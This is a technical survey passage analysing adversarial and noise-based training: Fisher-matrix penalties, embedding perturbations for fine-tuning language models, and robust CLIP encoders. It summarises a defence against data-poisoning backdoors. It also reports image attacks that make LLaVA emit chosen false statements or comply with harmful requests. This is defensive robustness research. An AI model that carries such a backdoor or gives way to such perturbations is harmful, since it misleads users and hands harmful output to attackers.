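A training method can also penalise the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, as training with small random noise does. The matrix has rank at most C − 1, so the trace is at most C − 1 times the largest eigenvalue, and with two classes the trace equals the largest eigenvalue. With ten classes, a trace of 9 could mean one eigenvalue of 9 or nine eigenvalues of 1. In the first case, the worst small perturbation of a given size changes the predictions nine times as much, measured by KL divergence.

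Roth and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to protect less well against iterative attacks than a penalty on σ₁. They present this as a prediction, not an experimental result. They also describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, set out to penalise the largest eigenvalue but changed the penalty twice to make it easier to compute. They first replaced F with the Fisher matrix for the output probabilities, which has only C rows. They then replaced its largest eigenvalue with its trace, which works out as

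Σ 1/p(k|x).

The first replacement drops the Jacobian, and with it all information about how the input affects the output. This leaves a penalty on confidence that is smallest when every class has the same probability. Shen and colleagues compare it to label smoothing, which trains a network on less certain labels.

In the toy classifier, this penalty even falls as the eigenvalue it was meant to control rises. If p is the probability of "cat", the largest eigenvalue of F is 25p(1 − p) and the penalty is 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, the eigenvalue is at its maximum of 6.25 and the penalty is at its minimum of 4. At p = 0.99, the eigenvalue is about 0.25 and the penalty is about 101.

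The penalty still made networks somewhat harder to fool. On MNIST, nine attacks needed perturbations about 1.2 to 1.7 times as large. One likely reason is that a network can become less confident by shrinking its scores, which also makes them less sensitive to the input. The penalty protected much better against the eigenvector attack of Zhao and colleagues than against others. With an L2 perturbation of length 6, which is very large for MNIST, that attack succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of images at the best setting, while one-step gradient attacks of the same length succeeded on more than 60 per cent.

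Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, keeps the dependence on the input and penalises the squared length of the loss's input gradient g, averaged over the training data. This penalty equals the trace of what he calls the input Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the same data. This matrix uses the loss on the training label, whereas VAT's Fisher matrix averages over the model's own predictions. For a single example, ggᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue differ only after averaging over examples.

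Granziol addresses data poisoning, in which an attacker adds mislabelled training images containing a small pattern, so that the trained network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the pattern appears. The defender doesn't know which direction in the input space the pattern occupies, which is a good reason to reduce sensitivity in all directions. Granziol proves that, under his penalty, sensitivity along a direction decays exponentially if changes to the weights can affect the gradient strongly enough in that direction. He concludes that sensitivity shrinks fastest in the most sensitive directions, but the rate he proves depends on how strongly weight changes affect the gradient, not on the size of the eigenvalue.

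In his experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made the poisoning less successful but always lowered test accuracy. Combining the penalty with data augmentation gave the defender a much better trade-off. These experiments don't show how a trace penalty performs against perturbations chosen after training.

### Is one iteration enough?

Miyato and colleagues found that one power iteration was enough for VAT, since using two or four did not lower the test error on ordinary images. Roth and colleagues argue that one is too few, but they were concerned with resistance to iterative attacks, so both can be right.

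An example with ten classes shows how the two findings are compatible. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of 4 and eight of 1, and the random start has equal components along all nine eigenvectors. After one iteration, the direction d has dᵀHd = 3.0, which is 75 per cent of the maximum of 4. After two iterations it reaches 98 per cent. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image gives an average dᵀHd of only 0.004. One iteration therefore provides most of the gain over random noise, and because each training step begins from a new random start, the penalty continues to act on all the sensitive directions. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, and can benefit from using more iterations to gain most of the remaining 25 per cent.

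Roth and colleagues also direct their criticism at input-gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training. These methods backpropagate the difference between the prediction and the label through the network once. The result is the dominant singular vector only if that difference matches the combination of scores that J can change most, which the label does not guarantee. VAT instead starts from a random input direction and multiplies it by the whole matrix H.

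Further iterations in VAT only improve the estimate of the dominant eigenvector at x, while the later steps of PGD can respond to how the network changes across the ball. The two searches agree under the conditions of Roth and colleagues' theorem because J is then the same everywhere in the ball. Where J changes, PGD can find more damaging perturbations than even the exact eigenvector gives, which may partly explain why the ten-step search of Uesato and colleagues outperformed their one-step version of VAT.

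SCP could help separate these effects, because it computes the eigenvector exactly but takes only one step. If it clearly outperformed the same training with a single power iteration, the accuracy of the direction at x would matter for robustness. If the two performed equally well, the advantage of PGD would have to come from taking several steps within the perturbation ball. Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison or test random directions.

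## Fine-tuning language models with perturbed word embeddings

VAT's search beat random noise in every direct comparison on small image classifiers, and did so again in its first application to text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings instead of the words themselves. Their network read a document one word at a time, with each word represented by a vector of 256 or 512 numbers, and predicted a label such as "positive review". They joined all the word vectors into one long vector and ran VAT's usual search on it, with one power iteration. The perturbation can spread over the whole document or fall mainly on a few words.

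Embeddings are learned parameters, so training can change their scale. If it multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the next layer's weights by 100, the predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε would change the scores by only a hundredth as much. The network could therefore lower its penalty without becoming smoother. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by shifting and rescaling the embeddings so that each dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 across the vocabulary, with words weighted by their frequency in the training text.

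Their main test used film reviews from IMDB, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews only | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial training, labelled reviews only | 6.21% |
| VAT, all reviews | 5.91% |

The network trained with VAT made about 370 fewer mistakes than the one trained without perturbations, and the one trained with random noise on the same reviews made about 150 fewer. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages by topic and every page has a label, the error rate was 0.90 per cent without perturbations, 0.85 per cent with random noise and 0.76 per cent with VAT.

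VAT raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of single-sentence film reviews, from 17.9 to 19.1 per cent. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the few, very short labelled sentences. Each training step used 512 unlabelled texts and 64 labelled ones. The unlabelled texts were Amazon reviews, so a mismatch between the two sources may also have contributed. Oliver and colleagues found such mismatches harmful on images. Adding adversarial training on the labelled sentences reduced the error to 16.6 per cent.

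### What stability between words can mean

A perturbed embedding does not match any word, and VAT's perturbations on IMDB were too small to turn one word into another. After the rescaling, a vector of 256 numbers has a typical length of 16. In the network trained without perturbations, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" (1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors) was 0.361, which means that two vectors of length 16 would be about 13.6 apart. A radius of 5 worked well on IMDB, so even a perturbation applied entirely to "good" would cover less than half the distance to "bad".

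The penalty makes the prediction change slowly as a word's vector moves, rather than testing the model on other wordings. This pushes apart the vectors of words that call for different predictions. Without perturbations, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words occur in similar sentences. Random noise moved "bad" only to sixth place, but VAT moved it to 21st.

Miyato and colleagues present the method only as a way to reduce test errors. Researchers who train chatbots to refuse harmful requests have since also used embedding perturbations as a defence.

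### SMART

Most later work concerns fine-tuning a large pretrained language model on a small labelled data set. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit a few thousand examples. To prevent this, *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) added two penalties to the ordinary loss.

One is a smoothing penalty on the embeddings, with a KL divergence that counts both directions:

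D[p(·|x), p(·|x + r)] + D[p(·|x + r), p(·|x)].

For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the symmetrised KL divergence is 0.37 + 0.51 = 0.88 in either order. For small r, both terms are about ½rᵀHr, so the sum is about twice VAT's penalty, and the symmetry matters only when the prediction changes a lot.

As in TRADES, SMART starts its search for r from Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵. It computes the gradient there, divides it by its largest entry, takes a step of 10⁻³, and clips every entry of r to between −10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. The step is 100 times this limit, so an entry of r ends at the limit whenever its gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest, and SMART in effect takes the signs of a single VAT-style gradient.

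The other penalty limits how much each update changes the model's predictions. It uses the same symmetric divergence to compare the prediction at x under the new weights with the prediction at x under a running average of earlier weights. Unlike the smoothing penalty, which discourages change between neighbouring inputs, it does not perturb x.

Jiang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on BERT-base, a network with 110 million parameters. The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In MNLI and RTE, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in MRPC it must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

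| Fine-tuning method | MNLI (393,000 examples) | RTE (2,500 examples) | MRPC (3,700 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 89.0 |
| Update limit only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 90.8 |
| Smoothing penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.2 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.3 |

On MNLI, most of the gain came from the smoothing penalty. On the two small data sets, where the gains were largest, either part alone gave most of the benefit.

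Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on ANLI, a dataset whose examples people wrote in three rounds to fool existing models. With RoBERTa-large, a network of 356 million parameters, SMART raised overall test accuracy from 53.7 to 57.1 per cent. Accuracy rose from 44.4 to 50.3 per cent on the third round but fell from 73.8 to 72.4 per cent on the first. This is some evidence that stability around embeddings helps with difficult real text, but the experiment had no random-noise control.

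### FreeLB and ALUM

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses the correct label as the target instead of the model's own prediction. It perturbs the embeddings of words or word fragments, without rescaling them, but not the vectors that encode each word's position. It starts from uniform random noise and takes K gradient steps to raise the loss, keeping the whole text's perturbation within an L2 limit.

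Each backward pass in this search also gives the gradient with respect to θ with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over the K points it visits and updates θ once, so each update takes K backward passes instead of the K + 1 in ordinary PGD training. The first point is the random start, so when K = 3, one of the three averaged gradients comes from random noise.

Zhu and colleagues also dealt with the dropout problem that affects VAT, by keeping the same units switched off throughout the search for a perturbation. Over five training runs with different random seeds, this raised the median score from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE and from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The standard deviations were around 1 point, so the evidence is stronger for CoLA than for RTE.

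They describe their embedding-space adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text can produce. That holds only if it can also make every change the text editor can. If the perturbations are limited to a small ball around each word's embedding, the ball contains no other word's embedding, so the adversary can't replace one word with another.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied VAT's penalty to pretraining as well. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and several words often fit the same gap. Treating the original word as the only right answer under perturbation would penalise sensible alternatives, so they used the model's own prediction as the target. Their method, ALUM, uses the same radius and single gradient step as SMART, but instead of limiting updates, it trains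 normally first and adds the smoothing penalty later.

Liu and colleagues trained a BERT model for a million steps, using ALUM for the second half. They estimated that an adversarial step takes about 1.5 times longer than an ordinary one. To match the total time, they trained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps, which works out at about 2.2 ordinary steps for each adversarial one. After the same fine-tuning, the scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, were 76.5 for the original model, 77.8 for the longer-trained model and 80.2 for the ALUM model. Longer training thus explains about a third of the improvement. Liu and colleagues did not report results for a model pretrained with random noise, which would have shown whether the gradient step was necessary.

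### R3F replaces the search with noise

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) applies random perturbation training to language models. Its method, R3F, keeps SMART's symmetric penalty but draws r at random, from a Gaussian or uniform distribution of size 10⁻⁵, instead of searching for the worst-case perturbation. R3F also does not limit updates.

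The table compares RoBERTa-large scores on the GLUE development sets. SST-2 tests sentiment, and the CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The scores for ordinary fine-tuning come from runs with longer training and a correction to the optimiser.

| Task | Ordinary, median of 10 seeds | FreeLB, median of 5 | SMART, as published | R3F, best of 10 | R3F, median of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
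| MNLI | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 |

R3F's best run matched or beat SMART's published score on every task here except RTE, where SMART was 3.5 points ahead. Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART themselves with ten seeds. Its median score was slightly lower than R3F's on MNLI (90.85 against 91.10) and slightly higher on SST-2 (96.6 against 96.2).

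Aghajanyan and colleagues' comparison with FreeLB is less fair, because they set their best of ten runs against FreeLB's median of five. By median score, FreeLB was ahead on three of the five tasks and R3F on two. FreeLB's scores had a standard deviation across seeds of 1.2 points on RTE, 0.9 on CoLA and 0.7 on MRPC, larger than the gap between the two medians on each of these tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning also had a higher median than R3F on SST-2, although Aghajanyan and colleagues report that their methods improved on it everywhere. On this evidence, random noise and adversarial search perform about equally well, and noise takes less compute.

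Aghajanyan and colleagues measure computation in forward passes and count a backward pass as two. By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning takes 3 units, R3F takes 4, and SMART or FreeLB with one search step takes 6. This is an undercount, because R3F's single backward pass has to go through two copies of the input. If each copy counts as a separate backward pass, ordinary fine-tuning takes one backward pass, R3F two and SMART three. By either count, R3F needs about two-thirds of SMART's computation.

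Later researchers did not always repeat the comparison. For example, the 2022 paper *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* took R3F's advantage as established, using R3F as a baseline and leaving out SMART and FreeLB.

### NEFTune and its later checks

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it answers requests rather than merely continuing text. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings during this stage. Each entry gets a uniform random number between −1 and 1, multiplied by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the text, d is the number of entries in each embedding, and α sets the size of the noise. The total L2 norm of the noise is about α/√3 for a text of any length. The model trains on the ordinary loss with noisy inputs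 and no smoothing penalty, as in the jitter experiments of the 1990s.

GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-2, a model with seven billion parameters fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction set, with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise to the word embeddings during fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2's share of wins from 29.8 to 64.7 per cent, and its average share across four instruction sets from 57.7 to 72.8 per cent. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the noise changed the way the model presented its answers more than the information in them.

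Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which grew from about 375 to 1,062 characters on average. Both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested this effect on the first LLaMA model, whose score rose from 32.4 to 62.0 per cent with noise. Forcing the model trained without noise to write equally long answers raised its score to only 38.6 per cent. Asking it for "a long and comprehensive response" raised the score to 48.0 per cent, about half of the gain, without retraining.

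GPT-4, the judge, also exaggerated the effect. The researchers compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the noise-trained model in 88 cases and the ordinary one in 30, with 22 draws. Leaving out draws, the noise-trained model won 75 per cent of their comparisons, but GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 93 per cent on the same pairs.

One experiment directly compared random noise (NEFTune) with a search for adversarial perturbations (FreeLB). On another instruction set, with ChatGPT as the judge, the ordinary model won 62.3 per cent of comparisons, FreeLB 63.5 and NEFTune 67.5. The experiment used one model and one data set, with no repeated seeds. The test has 805 instructions, so chance alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.7 points.

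Other groups found smaller effects. In a test with human raters in the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), a seven-billion-parameter model trained with NEFTune won 55 per cent of comparisons against the same model trained without it. The figure fell to 48 per cent when both models trained on the full set of four million examples. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) combined NEFTune with a different training objective and concluded that NEFTune's benefits depend on the setting. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) added noise to the wording of the instructions instead of the embeddings. Models with about 70 billion parameters improved, but results were inconsistent for those with seven or eight billion.

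### Noise and search side by side in 2026

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) compared these methods in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 200 examples from SQuAD and a seven-billion-parameter model on 200 examples from TweetQA, both question-answering tasks. The altered questions contain sound-alike words in SQuAD and missing letters in TweetQA.

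| Training method | SQuAD | SQuAD, altered | TweetQA | TweetQA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 58.9 | 47.3 | 68.1 | 51.6 |
| NEFTune | 59.7 | 48.1 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 44.0 | 76.6 | 60.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 40.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 |
| Random word edits | 58.9 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 53.1 |
| Worst of several rewritten texts | 59.8 | 52.2 | 80.8 | 65.6 |

Noise beat both searches on SQuAD, but FreeLB beat noise by 7 points on TweetQA. Neither result is conclusive, because the table doesn't report variation across seeds and 200 examples is very few. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, a one-step search in embedding space continued to outperform NEFTune as Cohen and colleagues corrupted more words.

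The last row of the table gives results for a search over real text. GPT-5.2 wrote several variants of each training example with typos and rephrasings, and the model was trained on whichever variant gave the highest loss. This method did best in every column, although there was no control that picked one of the same variants at random.

Typos show why the set of permitted changes matters. Deleting one letter can make the tokenizer split a word into different fragments, which moves the embeddings far outside any small ball around the original ones. On BLESS, a test of relations between words, accuracy with a deleted letter was 60.7 per cent after ordinary training, 60.8 after the embedding search and 61.2 after NEFTune. When Cohen and colleagues also trained on single-letter edits, using the gradient to choose the position of the edit, accuracy rose to 65.1 per cent. They didn't test edits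 at random positions, so the improvement may come from training on typos in general rather than from choosing the worst ones.

### Why noise might be enough

Neither text nor pretraining by itself explains the difference from images. The 2016 networks classified text and started from a pretrained language model, yet training with noise still worked less well than VAT.

A rough calculation suggests that R3F's gains don't come from the embedding noise. Suppose a two-class task has texts of 50 tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers, for a total of 51,200 inputs. With two classes, H has only one sensitive direction. R3F's noise and SMART's perturbation have about the same length, 0.002, but a random direction gives on average only 1/51,200 of the worst-case penalty. SMART doesn't find the worst direction exactly, but its penalty should be thousands of times larger than R3F's. Aghajanyan and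 colleagues tried penalty weights only between 0.1 and 5 on these tasks, which can't make up the difference. If stability around the embeddings were responsible for SMART's gains, R3F should have scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

Results from Cohen and colleagues also suggest that a radius of 10⁻⁵ is too small to matter. On Banking77, training with their one-step search gave 72.9 per cent accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 10⁻⁴ and 67.4 at 10⁻⁵, compared with 66.4 for ordinary training. The gain at 10⁻⁵ is within the variation between runs. They used a different model and a loss on the correct label, so the comparison with SMART is indirect.

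Dropout could explain the benefit that SMART and R3F share. R3F's experiments used a dropout rate of 0.1. As with VAT, dropout can make the two predictions differ even without noise, and the penalty then trains the network to give the same prediction whichever units are dropped. Running R3F with the noise set to zero would test this, but Aghajanyan and colleagues report no such run. Alternatively, a large model with little data may benefit mainly from a limit on how much it changes. SMART's results on RTE support this, since the limit on updates gave 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained without perturbing anything.

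NEFTune needs a different explanation, because its noise is much larger. With α = 5, 200 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each entry moves by up to 0.0055, several hundred times as far as in R3F. Still, when Jain and colleagues replaced each noisy vector with the nearest token embedding, no token changed at any noise level they used in training. A chatbot also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so H can have far more sensitive directions than in a two-class task, and random noise may move the embeddings along more of them. This explanation is conjecture, because nobody in these studies measured the eigenvalues of H.

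Jain and colleagues say they do not conclusively understand why NEFTune works, but they found signs that it reduces overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training examples and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and it copied less of the wording of the training responses. TeleChat's result fits this explanation, since a model trained on four million examples needs less protection against overfitting.

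## Making pretrained image encoders stable without labels

Some networks output a list of features instead of class probabilities, so the KL divergence can't measure how far their output has moved. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that an image and a text about the same thing get similar vectors.

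CLIP can sort photographs into classes for which it had no labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot classification*. The user encodes texts such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to the image's vector. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use CLIP's image encoder, and pass its output to a language model that describes the image or answers questions about it. An image that distorts the encoder's output can therefore disrupt many different systems.

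In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to resist adversarially perturbed images. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs neither labels nor captions.

### Staying close to a frozen copy

Let φ_org be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and φ the copy that training adjusts. For each image x, FARE minimises

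max ‖φ(x + r) − φ_org(x)‖²,

where the maximum is over perturbations r with an L-infinity norm of at most ε.

FARE uses this smoothing penalty alone, whereas VAT needs a loss on labelled examples to rule out a constant output. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a large FARE loss, because the targets φ_org(x) are fixed and differ from image to image. The permitted perturbations include r = 0, so the loss also limits how much the new encoder's vectors can differ from the original ones on unaltered images. The language models in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo learned to work with the original vectors. If the new vectors are close enough, engineers can swap the encoder without retraining anything else.

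Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small changes to an image's vector also preserve zero-shot classification. For example, if the vector has length 20 and moves by 1, its cosine similarity to any text's vector changes by at most 2 × 1/20 = 0.1.

### The zero gradient again

The gradient of FARE's distance with respect to r is

2 J(x + r)ᵀ [ φ(x + r) − φ_org(x) ],

where J is the Jacobian of φ. At the start of fine-tuning the two encoders are identical, so the bracket is zero at r = 0 and so is the gradient. As in VAT, only the second-order term remains. Here it is ‖Jr‖², so the worst short perturbation under an L2 limit points in the direction that J stretches most.

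As in TRADES, a PGD search starting at x would never move, so only rounding errors or the tiny effect of weight decay could get training started. *Robust CLIP* specifies ten steps of 1/255 but not the starting point. The code for a related defence, *CLIP Test time Counterattacks*, starts its attacks at a uniformly random point within the permitted range, and FARE presumably does something similar.

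The problem disappears once the encoders drift apart. Let e = φ(x) − φ_org(x) be the drift on the unaltered image. For small r, the distance is approximately

‖e‖² + 2eᵀJr + ‖Jr‖².

The middle term gives the search a slope at r = 0 and makes the squared distances for r and −r differ. For example, the toy classifier's score 3x₁ + 4x₂ can serve as an encoder with a single output. At x = (0, 0), before any drift, the steps (0.06, 0.08) and (−0.06, −0.08) both give a squared distance of 0.25. If fine-tuning has raised the output by 0.2 everywhere, the first step gives 0.7² = 0.49 and the second only 0.3² = 0.09. The worst perturbation now tends to push the vector further in the direction it has already drifted.

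This drift is large in practice. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original vectors on 500 ImageNet images, using a 100-step attack with a radius of 4/255. The distance was 904 for ordinary CLIP and 82 for the FARE encoder trained at that radius. The FARE encoder's distance was already 48 on the unaltered images, so more than half of that 82 was present before any attack.

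### Comparison with a label-based method

The main alternative when FARE appeared was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training applied to CLIP. It scores each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by the cosine similarity between the image and the text for that class, and trains the encoder to score the correct class highest under attack.

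Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its training uses only the ImageNet class names, so it can distort how images relate to any other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the image's vector, so training can arbitrarily change that length, which vision-language models use. In the same measurement on unaltered images, the TeCoA encoder's squared distance from the original vectors was 293, six times that of FARE. That test favours FARE, which is trained to minimise this distance, but the result helps explain how the two methods perform in other tasks.

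The original TeCoA encoder trained for ten passes through ImageNet, with two attack steps and a radius of 1/255. For a fairer comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with FARE's settings of two passes, ten attack steps and a radius of 2/255 or 4/255. Both methods used the ImageNet images, but only TeCoA used their labels. On a smaller encoder with a radius of 1/255, the new settings raised TeCoA's ImageNet accuracy from 54.6 to 70.3 per cent on unaltered images and from 35.8 to 53.2 per cent under attack.

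The table gives accuracy in per cent for the larger encoder that LLaVA uses. The "other sets" are 13 image datasets that neither method used for training. The attack combines two of AutoAttack's searches.

| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other sets, unaltered | Other sets, 2/255 | Other sets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
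| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's clearest advantage over TeCoA is on unaltered images from sets other than ImageNet, where it leads by about 7 points at both training radii. It is no more robust overall. TeCoA is far ahead on ImageNet, whose labels it used, and FARE's best encoder leads by only half a point at 4/255 on the other sets. Almost all of that lead comes from PCAM, a set of medical images in two classes. Both encoders get only 50 per cent of PCAM's unaltered images right, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0 per cent and TeCoA 30.9.

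Another group's comparison was less favourable to FARE. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares FARE with a method that uses labels, at a radius of 1/255. FARE was 3.4 points more accurate than that method on unaltered images but 23.8 points less accurate under attack.

FARE does better inside LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. The caption scores below measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question scores are percentages. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 examples for each task.

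| Encoder and training radius | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

The gap is again widest on unaltered images. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scores within 3 points of the original when answering questions, and training it took about 0.2 per cent of the computation OpenAI needed to train CLIP.

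### Attacks on the whole system

The attacks on LLaVA in the table use the gradient of the language model's output with respect to the pixels. They are therefore optimised to find the change in the encoder's output that most disrupts the answer, which need not be the largest change. Even with the more robust FARE encoder, an attack within the training radius reduces LLaVA's question-answering accuracy from 68.3 to 30.5 per cent. A small change in the encoder's vectors can have a large effect on the language model, which isn't part of FARE's loss.

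FARE's loss covers only the encoder's final summary vector for an image, whereas LLaVA uses vectors from the second-to-last layer, one for each image patch. Even a FARE loss of zero would not guarantee that the patch vectors stay the same. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the final vectors in the loss, but this needed more memory and brought no improvement.

An attacker who wants one particular output has a harder task. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, such as a false warning about vaccines or an instruction to sell stocks, and searched for perturbations that made LLaVA produce them. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 images at 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255 using FARE or TeCoA, it never succeeded, even at 4/255, though no successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. The search used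 10,000 steps per image. A shorter search would have been misleading, because 500 steps succeeded against the original encoder in only 59 per cent of cases at 2/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 to 14 of 40 requests, whichever encoder it used. Perturbations of 16/255 raised this to 24 with the original encoder but only to 15 with FARE, and perturbations of 64/255 raised it to 36 and 23. The robust encoder blocks much of what the image adds to the attack, but it doesn't make the language model refuse requests it already complies with when the image is unaltered. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness.

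Attackers can also change the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that earlier defences left CLIP's text encoder unprotected, and trains it with a loss similar to FARE's. Stability within a small pixel radius does not carry over to ordinary variation in photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural variations in classification, segmentation and question answering, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

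### Controlling the drift

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that FARE is unstable early in fine-tuning when the perturbation radius is large. At a radius of 8/255 or 10/255, accuracy on unaltered images dropped sharply and the encoder lost much of what it had learned in pretraining. Adding a penalty on ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖² lessened this degradation but made the encoder much less robust.

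LORE instead sets a limit on the drift,

‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖φ_org(x)‖²,

and minimises FARE's loss subject to it. A small second network learns how heavily to penalise drift for each image, and training raises this weight where the encoder exceeds the limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues report higher robustness than the simple penalty at the same accuracy on unaltered images. They also prove that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within 2√ρ of its original value. At ρ = 0.1, a value from their experiments, this bound is 0.63, which is too loose to guarantee that any classification stays the same. The evidence that LORE preserves accuracy is therefore experimental.

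Other researchers kept the text but made it more varied. An attack computed against "A photo of a dog" may not work against "a barking animal", so *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes each attack against the average of several descriptions of the class. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces the class names with captions, so that adversarial fine-tuning resembles CLIP's original training.

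### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits. They instead trained a robust CLIP model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of captioned images. At each training step, they used two to four PGD steps to perturb the images so that they matched the wrong captions, then trained the model to match them to the correct ones. This is adversarial training with captions in place of labels, so unlike FARE, it requires text.

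ΔCLIP classified 60.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly under perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 42.5 for TeCoA and 35.4 for FARE, although it had not trained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions, it scored 42.9 per cent, compared with 13.1 for TeCoA and 9.7 for FARE. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images was 74.8 per cent, close to the original CLIP's. But ΔCLIP is a larger network that takes larger images, and it trained with better captions and an additional captioning loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much of the gain comes from starting the adversarial training earlier.

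Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on images perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. This training targets the whole system and made LLaVA more robust than ΔCLIP alone did. The same training failed completely when LLaVA used the ordinary CLIP encoder.

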